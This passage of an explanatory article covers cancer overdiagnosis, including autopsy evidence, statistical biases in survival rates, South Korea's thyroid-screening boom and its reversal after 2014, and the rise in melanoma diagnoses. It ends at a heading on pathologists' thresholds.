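# Cancer overdiagnosis, AI screening and the optimization of proxy measures

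## What overdiagnosis is and how it shows in cancer statistics

Overdiagnosis is the diagnosis of a cancer that meets the pathological definition but would never have caused symptoms or death in that person's lifetime. It became a serious problem once doctors had tests that could find cancer in people who felt well. It explains much of the steep rise in diagnoses of thyroid cancer and melanoma in recent decades. It also occurs in breast screening, where researchers still disagree about how many people are overdiagnosed for each life saved.

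People get screened for cancer so that they can live longer or better lives. The number of cancers a screening program finds is a proxy for that outcome and is much easier to measure, but overdiagnosis raises the number without improving the outcome. This gap between proxy and outcome matters for the AI tools that now read mammograms and other scans. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

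### Overdiagnosis, false positives and misdiagnosis

*Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010), which later reviews build on, starts from the medical dictionary's definition of cancer as a disease whose natural course is fatal. That was accurate enough when patients came to a doctor because they had symptoms. Early detection then turned up some tumors that grow fast, some that grow slowly, some that stop growing and a few that shrink. A tumor can outgrow its blood supply, or the immune system can contain it. The word "cancer" on a pathology report therefore describes tissue at one moment and is a poor predictor of what the tissue will do next.

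An overdiagnosed cancer either never progresses or progresses so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. According to Welch and Black, whether a cancer is overdiagnosed depends on its size when doctors find it, how fast it grows, and the patient's risk of dying from other causes. Even a fast-growing cancer can be overdiagnosed if a scan finds it when it is tiny or when the patient has little time left. The same tumor might be overdiagnosed in an 85-year-old man with a failing heart, while finding it in a 50-year-old man might save his life.

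Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive, which is a test result that suggests cancer in a person who doesn't have it. *Cancer overdiagnosis* (Srivastava, Koay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient whose stool test is positive but whose colonoscopy finds neither cancer nor polyps. Follow-up testing doesn't correct an overdiagnosis in this way, because the biopsy confirms that the cancer is there. Overdiagnosis also differs from misdiagnosis, in which the doctor gets the disease wrong. A test can therefore become more accurate in the ordinary sense, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed cancers, while producing more overdiagnosis. Srivastava and colleagues expect this from more sensitive prostate tests that cannot tell indolent cancers from aggressive ones.

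Most of the harm comes from treatment. Doctors cannot tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so they tend to treat everyone. Overdiagnosed patients then risk injury from surgery, radiation or drugs that could not have helped them.

### The reservoir and the tests that reach it

Overdiagnosis requires a reservoir of undetected cancers in people without symptoms, and some activity that detects them. Most of what researchers know about the size of this reservoir comes from autopsies of people who died of other causes.

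The prostate and the thyroid are small enough for a pathologist to slice up completely. *Global Trends of Latent Prostate Cancer in Autopsy Studies* summarizes a meta-analysis of 29 autopsy studies, which estimated that undetected prostate cancer is present in 5% of men under 30 (95% confidence interval 3% to 8%) and 59% of men over 79 (48% to 71%). For the thyroid, Welch and Black describe a Finnish study in which pathologists examined 101 glands in slices 2.5 millimeters apart and found papillary cancer, the most common type, in 36% of them. Many of the tumors were smaller than the gap between slices, so the researchers estimated how many they had missed and concluded that with thin enough slices they would find one in nearly every adult.

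Welch and Black then compared each cancer's reservoir with the harm that the cancer does. Let *a* be the percentage of people who carry the undetected cancer, and *b* the percentage who will ever die of it or have it spread to distant organs. If doctors found the entire reservoir, about (*a* − *b*) / *a* of those diagnoses would be overdiagnoses.

| Cancer | Reservoir (*a*) | Lifetime risk of death or spread (*b*) | Overdiagnosed if doctors found all of it |
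|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, men over 60 | 30–70% | 4% | 87–94% |
| Thyroid, adults 50–70 | 36–100% | 0.1% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Breast, women 40–70 | 7–39% | 4% | 43–90% |

These are crude figures for an extreme case, since no screening test finds every cancer. But some lethal cancers start after the search, in tissue that was clean at the time, so *b* overstates how much of the reservoir is dangerous, which pushes the estimate of overdiagnosis somewhat too low.

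The thyroid range comes from a single Finnish study and an extrapolation from it. LeClair, Bell and colleagues (2021) pooled 12 autopsy populations in *Evaluation of Gender Inequity in Thyroid Cancer Diagnosis* and got much lower figures, 14.0% of women and 10.8% of men. Using these lower figures makes little difference to the conclusion, because the formula still gives 99% with a reservoir of 11%.

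The breast figures are less certain because they depend heavily on how thoroughly the pathologist searched. *Prevalence of incidental breast cancer and precursor lesions in autopsy studies* (Thomas, Del Mar and colleagues, 2017) combined 13 studies covering 2,363 women. An estimated 0.85% had an undetected invasive cancer, and 8.9% had an in situ cancer, one whose abnormal cells have not invaded the surrounding tissue. Another 9.8% had atypical hyperplasia, a precursor that is not yet cancer. In studies where pathologists examined 20 or more sections per woman, the odds of finding in situ cancer were 127 times higher than in less thorough studies. The margin of error is very wide (20 to 793), but the direction is clear. For invasive cancer, extra sections made no detectable difference. A more sensitive test would therefore mostly find additional in situ cancers.

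Screening is the obvious way to find cancers in the reservoir, and Welch and Black count informal searching as screening too, such as a doctor feeling the neck for lumps or checking the skin for moles. Doctors also find cancers by accident. For example, a surgeon may remove prostate tissue to relieve a blocked bladder and the laboratory finds cancer in it, or a scan for back pain may show a spot on a kidney. Up to half of CT scans to screen the colon show some abnormality outside it.

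LeClair and colleagues found unusually clear evidence that more searching, rather than more disease, can raise the number of diagnoses. Autopsies find small papillary thyroid cancers about equally often in women and men (odds ratio 1.07), and women and men die of thyroid cancer at almost the same rate. Yet by 2017 American doctors were diagnosing small, localized papillary cancers 4.39 times as often in women as in men. They diagnosed the more lethal types about equally often in both sexes. Women see doctors more often and get more neck ultrasounds, including for vague complaints such as fatigue, and doctors learn in medical school to expect thyroid cancer in women.

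### Why the evidence has to come from groups

A doctor can be sure that a patient was overdiagnosed only if the patient goes untreated and dies of something else, but almost everyone diagnosed with cancer gets treatment. A patient who is well twenty years after surgery may owe her life to the operation or may never have needed it, and her medical history would look the same either way.

There are rare exceptions. Japan once screened infants nationally for neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve tissue, and diagnoses in children under one year old rose almost fivefold. Some uneasy pediatric oncologists offered watchful waiting to 17 couples whose babies had small tumors that were doing no obvious damage. Welch and Black recount that eleven couples accepted, and the cancer regressed in all eleven babies. Researchers who later studied large-scale screening in Germany and Quebec found about twice as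 many neuroblastomas as expected and no change in deaths.

For adult cancers, the best evidence comes from randomized trials with long follow-up. At the end of such a trial, the screening group will have more diagnosed cancers than the control group. This does not by itself show overdiagnosis, because screening finds some cancers early that would have surfaced anyway. If that explained the whole excess, the control group would catch up over the following years as its own cancers began to cause symptoms, so any excess that persists is overdiagnosis.

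In the Mayo Clinic's lung trial, doctors screened people with chest X-rays and sputum tests. After six years, they had diagnosed 143 lung cancers in the screening group and 87 in the control group, a difference of 56. The difference shrank to 46 over the next five years and did not shrink further in the sixteen years after that. Welch and Black divide these 46 extra cancers by the 90 that screening itself had detected, which gives an overdiagnosis rate of 51%. Dividing by all 143 cancers in the screening group gives 32%. Both figures are correct, and published estimates of overdiagnosis often differ simply because researchers choose different denominators.

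Estimates of overdiagnosis also differ between trials of similar design. For lung screening with low-dose CT, Srivastava and colleagues cite an analysis of a Danish trial that put overdiagnosis at 67% of the cancers detected by screening, and a similar Italian trial that found no evidence of it. Few trials follow people long enough to resolve such differences, so researchers also rely on population statistics, which can mislead in other ways.

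### Lead time, slow cancers and the survival rate

Lead time is how much earlier a cancer is diagnosed because of screening. *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) illustrates its effect on survival rates with a group of patients who all die of cancer at 70. Without screening, symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, and the five-year survival rate is 0%. With screening, the patients are diagnosed at 60 and still die at 70, but the five-year survival rate is 100%.

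This is hard to see from inside a clinic. *Crunching Numbers*, a National Cancer Institute guide to screening statistics, quotes the biostatistician Donald Berry on a conversation with a "brilliant oncologist". The oncologist said that before mammography, their breast cancer patients had died within five years, but now patients were still coming back after fifteen, so screening was obviously very effective. Berry replied that lead time could account for the whole difference.

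Length-biased sampling is a separate effect that makes screening more likely to find slow-growing cancers than fast-growing ones. Take an invented population in which 100 fast-growing and 100 slow-growing cancers become detectable every year. The fast ones cause symptoms after six months, the slow ones after five years. On any given day, about 50 fast cancers and 500 slow ones are detectable but not yet causing symptoms. If everyone is screened that day, the test finds ten slow cancers for each fast one, although the two kinds arise equally often. Fast cancers tend to show up between screening rounds, as interval cancers. A cancer that will never cause symptoms stays detectable until the person dies, so repeated screening has decades to find it. Overdiagnosis of such cancers is the extreme case of length-biased sampling. Because of this bias, patients with screen-detected cancers have a better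 outlook as a group than other cancer patients, even before treatment.

Overdiagnosis inflates the survival rate even when lead time has no effect. In another invented example from Wegwarth and colleagues, 1,000 people have progressive cancer and 400 are alive five years after diagnosis, a survival rate of 40%. Screening then finds 2,000 more people whose cancers would never have progressed, and all of them are alive five years later. The survival rate rises to 80% (2,400 of 3,000), although the same 600 people have died.

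In general, if *N* people have progressive cancer, a share *s* of them survives, and screening adds *O* overdiagnosed people who all live, the survival rate becomes (*sN* + *O*) / (*N* + *O*). This rate approaches 100% as *O* grows, no matter how many of the original *N* survive. It can rise even when screening does harm. Suppose treatment kills 50 of the 2,000 overdiagnosed people in the example. Deaths rise from 600 to 650, but the survival rate also rises, from 40% to 78%.

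Neither distortion affects mortality, because its denominator is the whole population, diagnosed or not. If the 600 deaths occur over five years in a city of a million people, mortality is 12 per 100,000 per year with or without screening. Downey (2026) points out that survival rates, by contrast, can improve over time even if early detection has no benefit and treatment does not work.

Politicians and doctors have both misread survival rates. Running for US president in 2007, Rudy Giuliani said that his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States and would have been only 44% in England. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) notes that prostate cancer mortality was about the same in the two countries, and that Americans were screened far more. When Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed 412 American primary care physicians, 76% said that better survival rates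 prove that screening saves lives, nearly as many as the 81% who said the same of lower mortality.

Survival rates can still be informative. In 2000 Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin compared trends across the 20 most common solid tumors and found no correlation between changes in five-year survival and changes in mortality (r = 0.00), but a moderate one between changes in survival and changes in incidence (r = 0.49). Lichtenberg objected that they should have controlled for incidence, which also affects mortality. *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?*, his reanalysis of American and Australian data, found a highly significant correlation between survival and mortality after that adjustment. The two results are compatible, because survival carries information about treatment once one knows how much of its rise comes from extra diagnoses, which a survival rate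 alone does not show.

### Reading incidence, mortality and metastatic incidence together

Incidence is meant to measure how often a disease occurs, but it actually measures how often doctors diagnose it, which depends on how often they look, how small an abnormality their tests can detect, and how readily pathologists call it cancer. In *Epidemiologic Signatures in Cancer* (2019), Welch, Kramer and Black therefore recommend never interpreting incidence alone. They plotted incidence and mortality for American cancers from 1975 to 2015 and matched the resulting patterns, which they call signatures, to likely explanations.

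| Incidence | Mortality | Likely explanation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Falling | Better treatment | Hodgkin's lymphoma, chronic myeloid leukemia |
| Rising, then falling | Rising, then falling | More disease, then less | Lung cancer |
| Falling | Falling | Less disease | Stomach, cervical and colorectal cancer |
| Rising | Stable | Overdiagnosis | Thyroid cancer, kidney cancer, melanoma |
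| Rising | Falling | Better treatment, screening or both, with overdiagnosis or more disease | Breast cancer |

In lung cancer, by contrast, incidence and mortality rose and fell together, about three decades after smoking did, first in men and then in women. Changes in exposure take decades to affect cancer rates, so a jump within a few years usually comes from a change in medical practice. Prostate cancer incidence rose sharply when blood testing for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) became widespread and later fell almost to its 1975 level, which no plausible change in the underlying disease could explain.

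Where registries record it, Welch and colleagues add a third measure, metastatic incidence, which is the rate at which people are first diagnosed with cancer that has already spread to distant parts of the body. It depends less on how hard doctors look for small tumors, so it should rise if dangerous cancer is really becoming more common. But better scans also raise it slightly, with no change in the disease, because they pick up tiny metastases that doctors would once have missed.

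A fall in metastatic incidence also needs careful interpretation. The incidence of metastatic prostate cancer dropped markedly after PSA testing began, which is good evidence that screening was catching some cancers before they spread. But metastatic incidence only counts cancers that have already spread when they are first diagnosed, so it leaves out patients whose cancer is caught early but can still spread and kill them years later.

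Overdiagnosis accounts for several findings about kidney cancer together, although each has another possible explanation. American incidence rose from 7.1 to 13.4 per 100,000 between 1975 and 2005, while deaths and metastatic incidence stayed roughly level. No program screens for kidney cancer, but doctors were ordering many more abdominal scans. In a separate study, radiologists measured 53 kidney tumors at least twice before surgery. Of these, 21 were growing so slowly that they would take more than two years to double in volume, and 7 were shrinking.

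Rising incidence with flat mortality is therefore strong evidence of overdiagnosis in a population, but it does not show which patients were overdiagnosed and gives only a rough idea of how many were.

### Could better treatment be hiding a real rise?

The main alternative explanation is that dangerous cancer is becoming more common while better treatment prevents the extra deaths. If the number of progressive cancers doubled while treatment halved the chance of dying from them, mortality would stay flat. *LDCT screening for lung cancer in East Asian never-smokers*, a 2026 paper, argues that population trends can exaggerate overdiagnosis because incidence rises with exposure to risk as well as with screening, and mortality depends on treatment as well as on how much disease there is. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a review of thyroid cancer from the same year, adds that the trends can also reflect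 aging populations, changes in how pathologists classify tumors, and differences in how completely registries record cases.

Welch and colleagues reply that the two trends would have to balance each other year after year, which would be "a remarkable coincidence". Mortality would fall if treatment improved a little too fast and rise if it improved a little too slowly. Their argument is persuasive when mortality stays level for decades and nobody can point to a powerful new treatment. It is weaker if some real increase accompanies a larger amount of overdiagnosis, because that would produce nearly the same curves. It is also weaker for a cancer that doctors can almost always cure, since even a substantial real increase would add few deaths. Mortality may also reflect incidence from many years earlier. *The Mortality-to-Incidence Ratio Is Not a Valid Proxy for Cancer Survival* points out that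 women who died of breast cancer in 2009 could have been diagnosed in 1994 or earlier.

Researchers have some ways to test whether cancer is becoming more common while better treatment holds down deaths. One is to look at autopsies. LeClair and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the reservoir of undetected thyroid cancer had not grown over time, which is hard to reconcile with an epidemic of new disease. Another is to compare diagnoses and deaths in the years before treatment improved. *Global epidemiological trends in the incidence and mortality for melanoma* ends its comparison at 2014 so that new drugs for advanced melanoma could not hold down the death rate. In England and Wales, diagnoses had by then risen more than fivefold in women and tenfold in men since 1971, while death rates had less than doubled. Treatment cannot explain a gap of that size, though the increase in deaths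 means that the disease may also have become somewhat more common.

Rising diagnoses in young adults have revived the dispute over overdiagnosis. *The Rise in Early-Onset Cancer in the US Population* (Patel et al., 2025) examined the eight cancers whose incidence was rising fastest among Americans under 50. Diagnoses of these cancers had doubled since 1992, but their combined death rate was 5.9 per 100,000 in both 1992 and 2022, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *What If Early Cancer Rise Isn't What It Seems?*. Patel and colleagues conclude that most of the increase in diagnoses comes from closer searching for cancer. However, mortality had risen slightly for colorectal and endometrial cancer, which suggests that some of the increase in those two is real.

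## Thyroid cancer: ultrasound screening in South Korea

South Korea has had by far the largest recorded rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses. *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer* reports that incidence in 2011 was 15 times the 1993 rate, yet few Koreans died of the disease in either year. Between those years, clinics began scanning healthy people's necks with ultrasound. After some Korean doctors publicly objected in 2014, diagnoses fell sharply, which gave researchers a rare chance to study the effects of reduced screening.

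### From a check-up to an operation

The thyroid is a gland at the front of the neck that makes hormones that regulate metabolism. Many people have lumps in it, called nodules, and most are harmless.

The South Korean government launched a national cancer screening program in 1999 that did not cover thyroid cancer. But many clinics already owned ultrasound machines and sold thyroid scans as an extra for $30 to $50, which patients paid themselves. Women often had the scan when they went for breast screening (*Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer*). *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) drew international attention to these scans. Welch later told The ASCO Post that doctors who earned a fee for each service could easily sell them (*South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*).

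If the scan shows a nodule, the doctor examines its shape and edges, looks for calcium deposits and checks the nearby lymph nodes. *Does a Lump in the Thyroid Always Mean Cancer?* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026) explains that if the nodule looks suspicious, the doctor may do a fine-needle biopsy, drawing out some cells for a pathologist to examine. If the pathologist finds cancer, it is nearly always papillary. During the boom, patients diagnosed with it almost always had surgery.

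This sequence quickly became routine. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) cites a count from ten major hospitals, where the number of thyroid ultrasounds almost doubled between 2001 and 2004 and the number of ultrasound-guided needle biopsies almost quadrupled.

Clinics still had far more thyroid cancers to find than they were diagnosing. If Koreans resemble the people in the autopsy studies that LeClair and colleagues pooled, more than one adult in ten has an undetected papillary cancer. That would be several million cancers in a country of about 52 million people. Even at the peak, doctors diagnosed fewer than 45,000 a year.

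### Evidence that scanning drove the rise

*Thyroid Cancer Screening in South Korea Increases Detection of Papillary Cancers* (2016) compared thyroid cancer screening and incidence across the country's 16 administrative regions. The screening data came from a 2010 survey in which 226,873 people said whether they had been screened in the previous two years. Regions with more screening had a much higher incidence of thyroid cancer (r = 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.82), but the difference was only in papillary cancer.

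The same study found no association between screening and thyroid cancer deaths (r = −0.08). That result is much weaker evidence because its confidence interval, −0.59 to 0.63, is consistent with either a considerable benefit or a considerable harm. The deaths also occurred between 2007 and 2010, too early for recent screening to have prevented many.

Regions differ in other ways, including wealth, so comparing income groups is a useful check. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that richer Koreans had more screening, more diagnoses and more complications from surgery, while poorer Koreans had higher mortality. The study used lung cancer and stroke as controls, and richer people had fewer cases of both and fewer deaths from them. If richer people bought more scans, that would explain why they had more thyroid cancer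 diagnoses but lower mortality, which would otherwise be odd.

The most detailed evidence comes from a study by Park, Oh and colleagues in the *BMJ*. They drew a random sample of patients from the national cancer registry for 1999, 2005 and 2008, obtained the medical records of 5,796 of them, and recorded each tumor's size, how far it had spread and how doctors had found it. Incidence rose from 6.4 per 100,000 in 1999 to 40.7 in 2008. Adding up their figures for each method of detection gives the following rates.

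| Tumor size | Incidence in 1999 | Incidence in 2008 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 mm | 1.19 | 23.88 | 20-fold |
| 10–20 mm | 1.64 | 11.34 | 7-fold |
| 20–30 mm | 1.19 | 2.31 | 1.9-fold |
| 30 mm or more | 1.46 | 2.00 | 1.4-fold |

Tumors under 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase. The share of patients whose cancer was recorded as found by screening grew from 15% to 56%.

Patients recorded as having come in with symptoms accounted for 18.7% of the increase, even though screening should not affect their numbers. But the median tumor size in this group fell from 20 mm to 9 mm, and a 9 mm tumor is usually too small for anyone to feel. Park, Oh and colleagues argue that symptoms cannot have led to the discovery of so many tumors this small. If they are right, ultrasound also found many of these tumors, and the 56% is too low.

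Other causes are hard to find. Ionizing radiation is the only confirmed risk factor for thyroid cancer, and the researchers knew of no new source of it in Korea apart from medical scans and treatments, which they thought would contribute little.

### What surgery did to patients

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, followed all 434,228 people in the national insurance database who were diagnosed with thyroid cancer between 2005 and 2018. Surgeons removed the entire thyroid in 66% of them and part of it in 24%. Only 10% had no thyroid surgery. About 44% received radioactive iodine, which destroys thyroid tissue left after surgery.

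People without a thyroid must take replacement hormone for life, and many who keep part of the gland need it too. In this group, 92% had a prescription for more than 90 days.

Surgery can also damage structures next to the thyroid. Four parathyroid glands behind it control blood calcium, and patients whose glands stop working can develop tingling, cramps and, in severe cases, seizures. The nerves that move the vocal cords run beside the thyroid, and injuring one can leave the patient hoarse. Ahn, Kim and Welch examined insurance claims for more than 15,000 Koreans who had had the operation. According to The ASCO Post, 11% had underactive parathyroid glands and 2% had a paralyzed vocal cord.

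About 41,000 of the patients diagnosed in 2012 had surgery, an estimate based on the registry's count of diagnoses and the share of patients who had surgery in Kim and colleagues' data. At the rates above, about 4,500 of them would have had parathyroid damage and about 800 a paralyzed vocal cord, compared with 376 Koreans who died of thyroid cancer that year.

### The reversal after 2014

In 2014 eight doctors formed the Physician Coalition for Prevention of Overdiagnosis of Thyroid Cancer and said in an open letter that ultrasound screening was the likely cause of the boom in diagnoses (Literary Hub, *How Overdiagnosing Can Go Terribly Wrong*). They also made their case on television (MDedge, *Thyroid cancer overdiagnosis reaches beyond affluent regions*). Thyroid cancer operations fell by 35% within a year (Ahn and Welch, 2015, *South Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic": Turning the Tide*).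 A government-led task force then issued a guideline that did not recommend routine thyroid ultrasound for healthy people.

The figures below come from two publications by staff of the national cancer registry. Those up to 2018 are from *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies* (Jung, Park and Kang, 2025), and those for 2022 are from *Cancer Statistics in Korea* (Park, Jung and colleagues).

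| Year | New diagnoses | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 12,833 | 330 |
| 2012 | 44,798 | 376 |
| 2015 | 25,576 | 341 |
| 2018 | 29,070 | 372 |
| 2022 | 33,914 | 404 |

Diagnoses fell by 43% in three years, while deaths stayed in the same narrow range. The number of deaths has risen slightly since 2015, but the population has also aged. Age-adjusted mortality fell from 1.06 per 100,000 in 2012 to 0.80 in 2018 and kept falling through 2022, according to the registry's trend analysis.

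This episode resembles an experiment because doctors' behavior changed abruptly, while the disease itself could not have changed that fast. If the tumors that doctors stopped finding had been dangerous, they would have kept growing, and patients would eventually have been diagnosed with large or widespread cancers. However, nobody randomly assigned people to screening, and there is no comparison group. Diagnoses also fell slightly in 2013, before the campaign, though most of the decline came in 2014 and 2015.

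Treatment has also become less aggressive. Kim and colleagues found that the share of newly diagnosed patients who had no thyroid surgery rose from 7.9% in 2012 to 14.9% in 2018, partly because more doctors were willing to monitor small cancers. In 2018, surgeons left part of the gland in place in more than half of operations.

Incidence has been rising again since 2016, by 5.6% a year up to 2022, and thyroid cancer has been the most common cancer in Korea since 2019. The newest figure is 35,440 diagnoses in 2023, about four-fifths of the 2012 peak (Jung and Jung, 2026, *Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea*).

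The rebound may have come from clinics scanning more people again, or from cancers that went undetected after 2014 and are now causing symptoms. The second explanation would weaken the campaigners' case, and if it were right, the share of cancers that have spread beyond the thyroid should be growing. In the figures from Jung, Park and Kang, that share rose from 53.5% in 2012 to 57.7% in 2015, as doctors found fewer small tumors, then fell to 52.8% by 2018. This suggests that the early part of the rebound came from renewed scanning. Jung and Jung (2026) caution in a companion paper, *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*, that registry data cannot settle the matter because they do not record why each patient had a scan.

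### Estimates for other countries

Vaccarella and colleagues (2016), in *Worldwide Thyroid-Cancer Epidemic?*, estimated overdiagnosis in 12 high-income countries from patients' ages at diagnosis. Before ultrasound, thyroid cancer became steadily more common with age, like most cancers. As scanning spread, the extra diagnoses clustered in middle age, especially among women. The researchers calculated the incidence each age group would have had if the age curve had kept its earlier shape, and counted cases above that level as overdiagnosis.

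By this method, about 90% of thyroid cancers diagnosed in Korean women between 2003 and 2007 were overdiagnosed. According to ecancer, an oncology news and education site, the estimates for women in the same period were 70% to 80% in Australia, France, Italy and the United States, and about 50% in Japan, England, Scotland and the Nordic countries. For men, they were about 70% in France, Italy and Korea, 45% in Australia and the United States, and under 25% in the other countries. Over two decades, the estimates add up to more than 470,000 women and 90,000 men overdiagnosed in these countries.

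The method assumes that only scanning changed the shape of the age curve, so a new cause of cancer that mainly affected middle-aged women would inflate the estimates. But for Korea, a much cruder calculation gives a similar answer. If every diagnosis in 1999 was necessary and the true rate of disease then stayed the same, the rise from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 means that 84% of the diagnoses in 2008 were surplus. Some of that surplus would be cancers that would have been diagnosed later anyway, but the low death rate suggests that few of the surplus cancers were dangerous.

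### Large tumors, rising death rates and slow cancers

Critics of the overdiagnosis explanation argue that better detection cannot fully account for the rise in thyroid cancer, because large tumors have increased as well as small ones. Park, Oh and colleagues cite an American registry study in which large tumors and tumors extending outside the thyroid became more common between 1983 and 2006, and Australian data showing a rise in advanced as well as early cancers.

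In South Korea, cancers that had spread to nearby tissue or lymph nodes increased eightfold between 1999 and 2008, a slightly larger increase than for cancers confined to the thyroid. In papillary cancer, such spread often has little effect on survival. Even among tumors under 10 mm, more than a fifth had reached the lymph nodes. Five-year relative survival for Korean patients with this kind of spread was 100.1%, meaning they were as likely to be alive as other Koreans of the same age and sex. Cancers that had spread to distant organs barely increased over the same period.

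The largest tumors are a better test, and they give the critics slight support. The incidence of tumors of 30 mm or more rose from 1.46 to 2.00 per 100,000, and screening found most of the additional ones. The rate of tumors this size found because of symptoms was 0.97 in both years. If screening had only found some of these tumors earlier, that rate should have fallen a little, so large cancers may have become slightly more common. The American Thyroid Association likewise concluded that the study did not definitively rule out a true increase. But large tumors account for less than 2% of the overall increase.

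A more worrying objection is that thyroid cancer may have become deadlier since doctors cut back on scanning. Kim and colleagues found that the death rate among patients fell from 1.94 per 1,000 person-years for those diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. They suggest that doctors may now be overlooking some high-risk patients.

Jung, Park and Kang reply that this is a death rate among patients, so it can be distorted in the same way as a survival rate, and it rises when doctors diagnose fewer harmless cancers. If 300 people a year have a lethal thyroid cancer, they make up 0.7% of the roughly 43,000 patients diagnosed in 2013 and 1.0% of the roughly 29,000 diagnosed in 2018. The drop in diagnoses alone would raise the death rate among patients by almost half.

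That effect is too small to explain a rate that more than tripled. The rest of the increase may come from differences in the length of follow-up, which ended in 2019. Patients diagnosed in 2018 were followed for at most two years, including the first year after diagnosis, when the risk of death is highest. For those diagnosed in 2013, that first year was averaged with several safer ones. Kim and colleagues also compared deaths within one year of diagnosis, which removes this problem. These deaths were lowest for patients diagnosed from 2012 to 2014, and higher by similar amounts for those diagnosed before and after. This pattern would be expected if diagnoses of harmless cancers rose for a few years and then fell, though it does not exclude some missed high-risk cases.

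American studies have also reported rising mortality. In *Long-Term Changes in the Mortality Rates of Thyroid Cancer in Korea*, Choi, Kim and colleagues cite two that linked deaths to the original diagnoses and found increases of 1.1% and 1.35% a year. The second study interpreted this as a sign of a real increase in dangerous thyroid cancer in the United States, which may explain part of the rise in diagnoses.

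Choi and colleagues also show that Korean mortality was only roughly stable. The age-adjusted death rate rose from 0.19 per 100,000 in 1985 to 0.77 in 2002, then fell to 0.36 by 2020. They cannot fully explain either change, but they suggest that earlier detection and better treatment probably contributed to the fall. Screening may therefore have saved some lives.

Thyroid cancer mortality fell by 0.41 per 100,000, or about 210 deaths a year in a population of 52 million. That is a rough ceiling on how many deaths screening prevented each year. In 2012 doctors diagnosed about 41,000 more thyroid cancers than in 1999, so even if screening caused the entire fall in mortality, it would have taken nearly 200 extra diagnoses to prevent each death. Screening probably caused much less of it, because mortality began falling around 2003, before most of the extra diagnoses.

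Thyroid cancer usually progresses slowly, which makes these mortality figures harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues cite a study of papillary cancer in which the risk of death peaked around 10 years and again around 20 years after surgery. Screening in the 2000s could therefore still be preventing deaths today, and the 2014 cutback could still cause some. A randomized trial could directly measure the effect of screening on deaths, but according to *Beyond Overdiagnosis* none has confirmed a benefit from thyroid screening. The 2022 figures cover only eight years since the campaign, so they rule out a rapid rise in deaths but not a delayed one in the 2030s.

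## Melanoma: more skin checks, more biopsies and lower diagnostic thresholds

Melanoma is a cancer of the cells that make pigment, usually in the skin. American doctors now diagnose it about six times as often per person as they did 40 years ago. The death rate stayed broadly flat until the mid-2010s, when new drugs for advanced melanoma began to lower it.

The rise in melanoma diagnoses has more than one source, unlike the rise in thyroid cancer in South Korea, which came mostly from one test. Doctors examine more skin and biopsy more of what they see, and pathologists call more of the biopsies cancer. Some of the rise could also be a real increase in disease, because ultraviolet light causes melanoma and people's exposure to it may have grown.

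The size of the rise depends heavily on whether researchers count melanoma in situ, which has not grown beyond the top layer of the skin. *Age and Cohort Trends of Malignant Melanoma in the United States* puts the incidence of melanoma at 10.5 per 100,000 in 1980 and 25.38 in 2017, a 2.4-fold increase. In situ melanoma rose much faster, from less than 1 per 100,000 in 1973 to 14 in 2006. The sixfold figure appears to combine the two. By 2020 American doctors were diagnosing about 100,000 invasive melanomas a year and roughly as many in situ, according to Undark's *Are We Screening Too Much for Skin Cancer?*

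### From a skin check to a biopsy

The number of melanoma diagnoses depends on how many people doctors examine, how many spots they biopsy per person, and what share of the biopsies pathologists call melanoma. These quantities multiply, so modest increases in each can produce a large increase in diagnoses. If each rose by 80%, diagnoses would rise almost sixfold (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 5.8) with no change in the disease.

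Skin checks became common after campaigns in the early 1980s urged Americans to have their moles examined. Since 1985, dermatologists have done more than 2.8 million free checks through an American Academy of Dermatology program. Undark reports that they found 278,000 suspicious spots and 31,500 suspected melanomas. AAFP's *Are primary care physicians overdiagnosing cutaneous melanoma?* cites a 2011 survey in which more than half of American family physicians and general internists said they did full-body skin cancer screening exams.

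A study in western Pennsylvania covered nearly 600,000 people aged 35 and older who saw a primary care doctor between 2014 and 2018, about 24% of whom had at least one recorded skin screening. Phillips reports in *Study Adds to Debate about Screening for Melanoma* that doctors were 160% more likely to diagnose an in situ melanoma in the screened patients than in the others, and 80% more likely to diagnose a stage 1 melanoma, which is still thin. The study did not assign patients to screening at random, and people who accept a skin check may differ from those who don't, for instance by being more health-conscious. But the excess was largest for the melanomas least likely to be dangerous, as one would expect if screening finds indolent cancers that would otherwise go undetected.

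Doctors have also lowered the threshold for a biopsy. Many now use a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows moles in more detail than the naked eye can see. Doctors find more melanomas with it than by eye alone, but they also notice spots less than 6 millimeters across, about the width of a pencil eraser, that they might once have ignored. Benjamin Mazer, a pathologist at Johns Hopkins Hospital, told Undark that the vast majority of biopsies now come from small, thin lesions.

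Among older Americans insured through Medicare, the share who had a skin biopsy nearly doubled between 2004 and 2017. Melanoma incidence in people aged 65 and older doubled over the same period, according to ecancer. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that more biopsies caused the increase in incidence. If the only change had been that doctors were biopsying less suspicious spots, a smaller share of biopsies should have found melanoma, but that share seems to have held steady. Either there was more melanoma to find, or pathologists had become more willing to diagnose it.

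### How pathologists' thresholds moved

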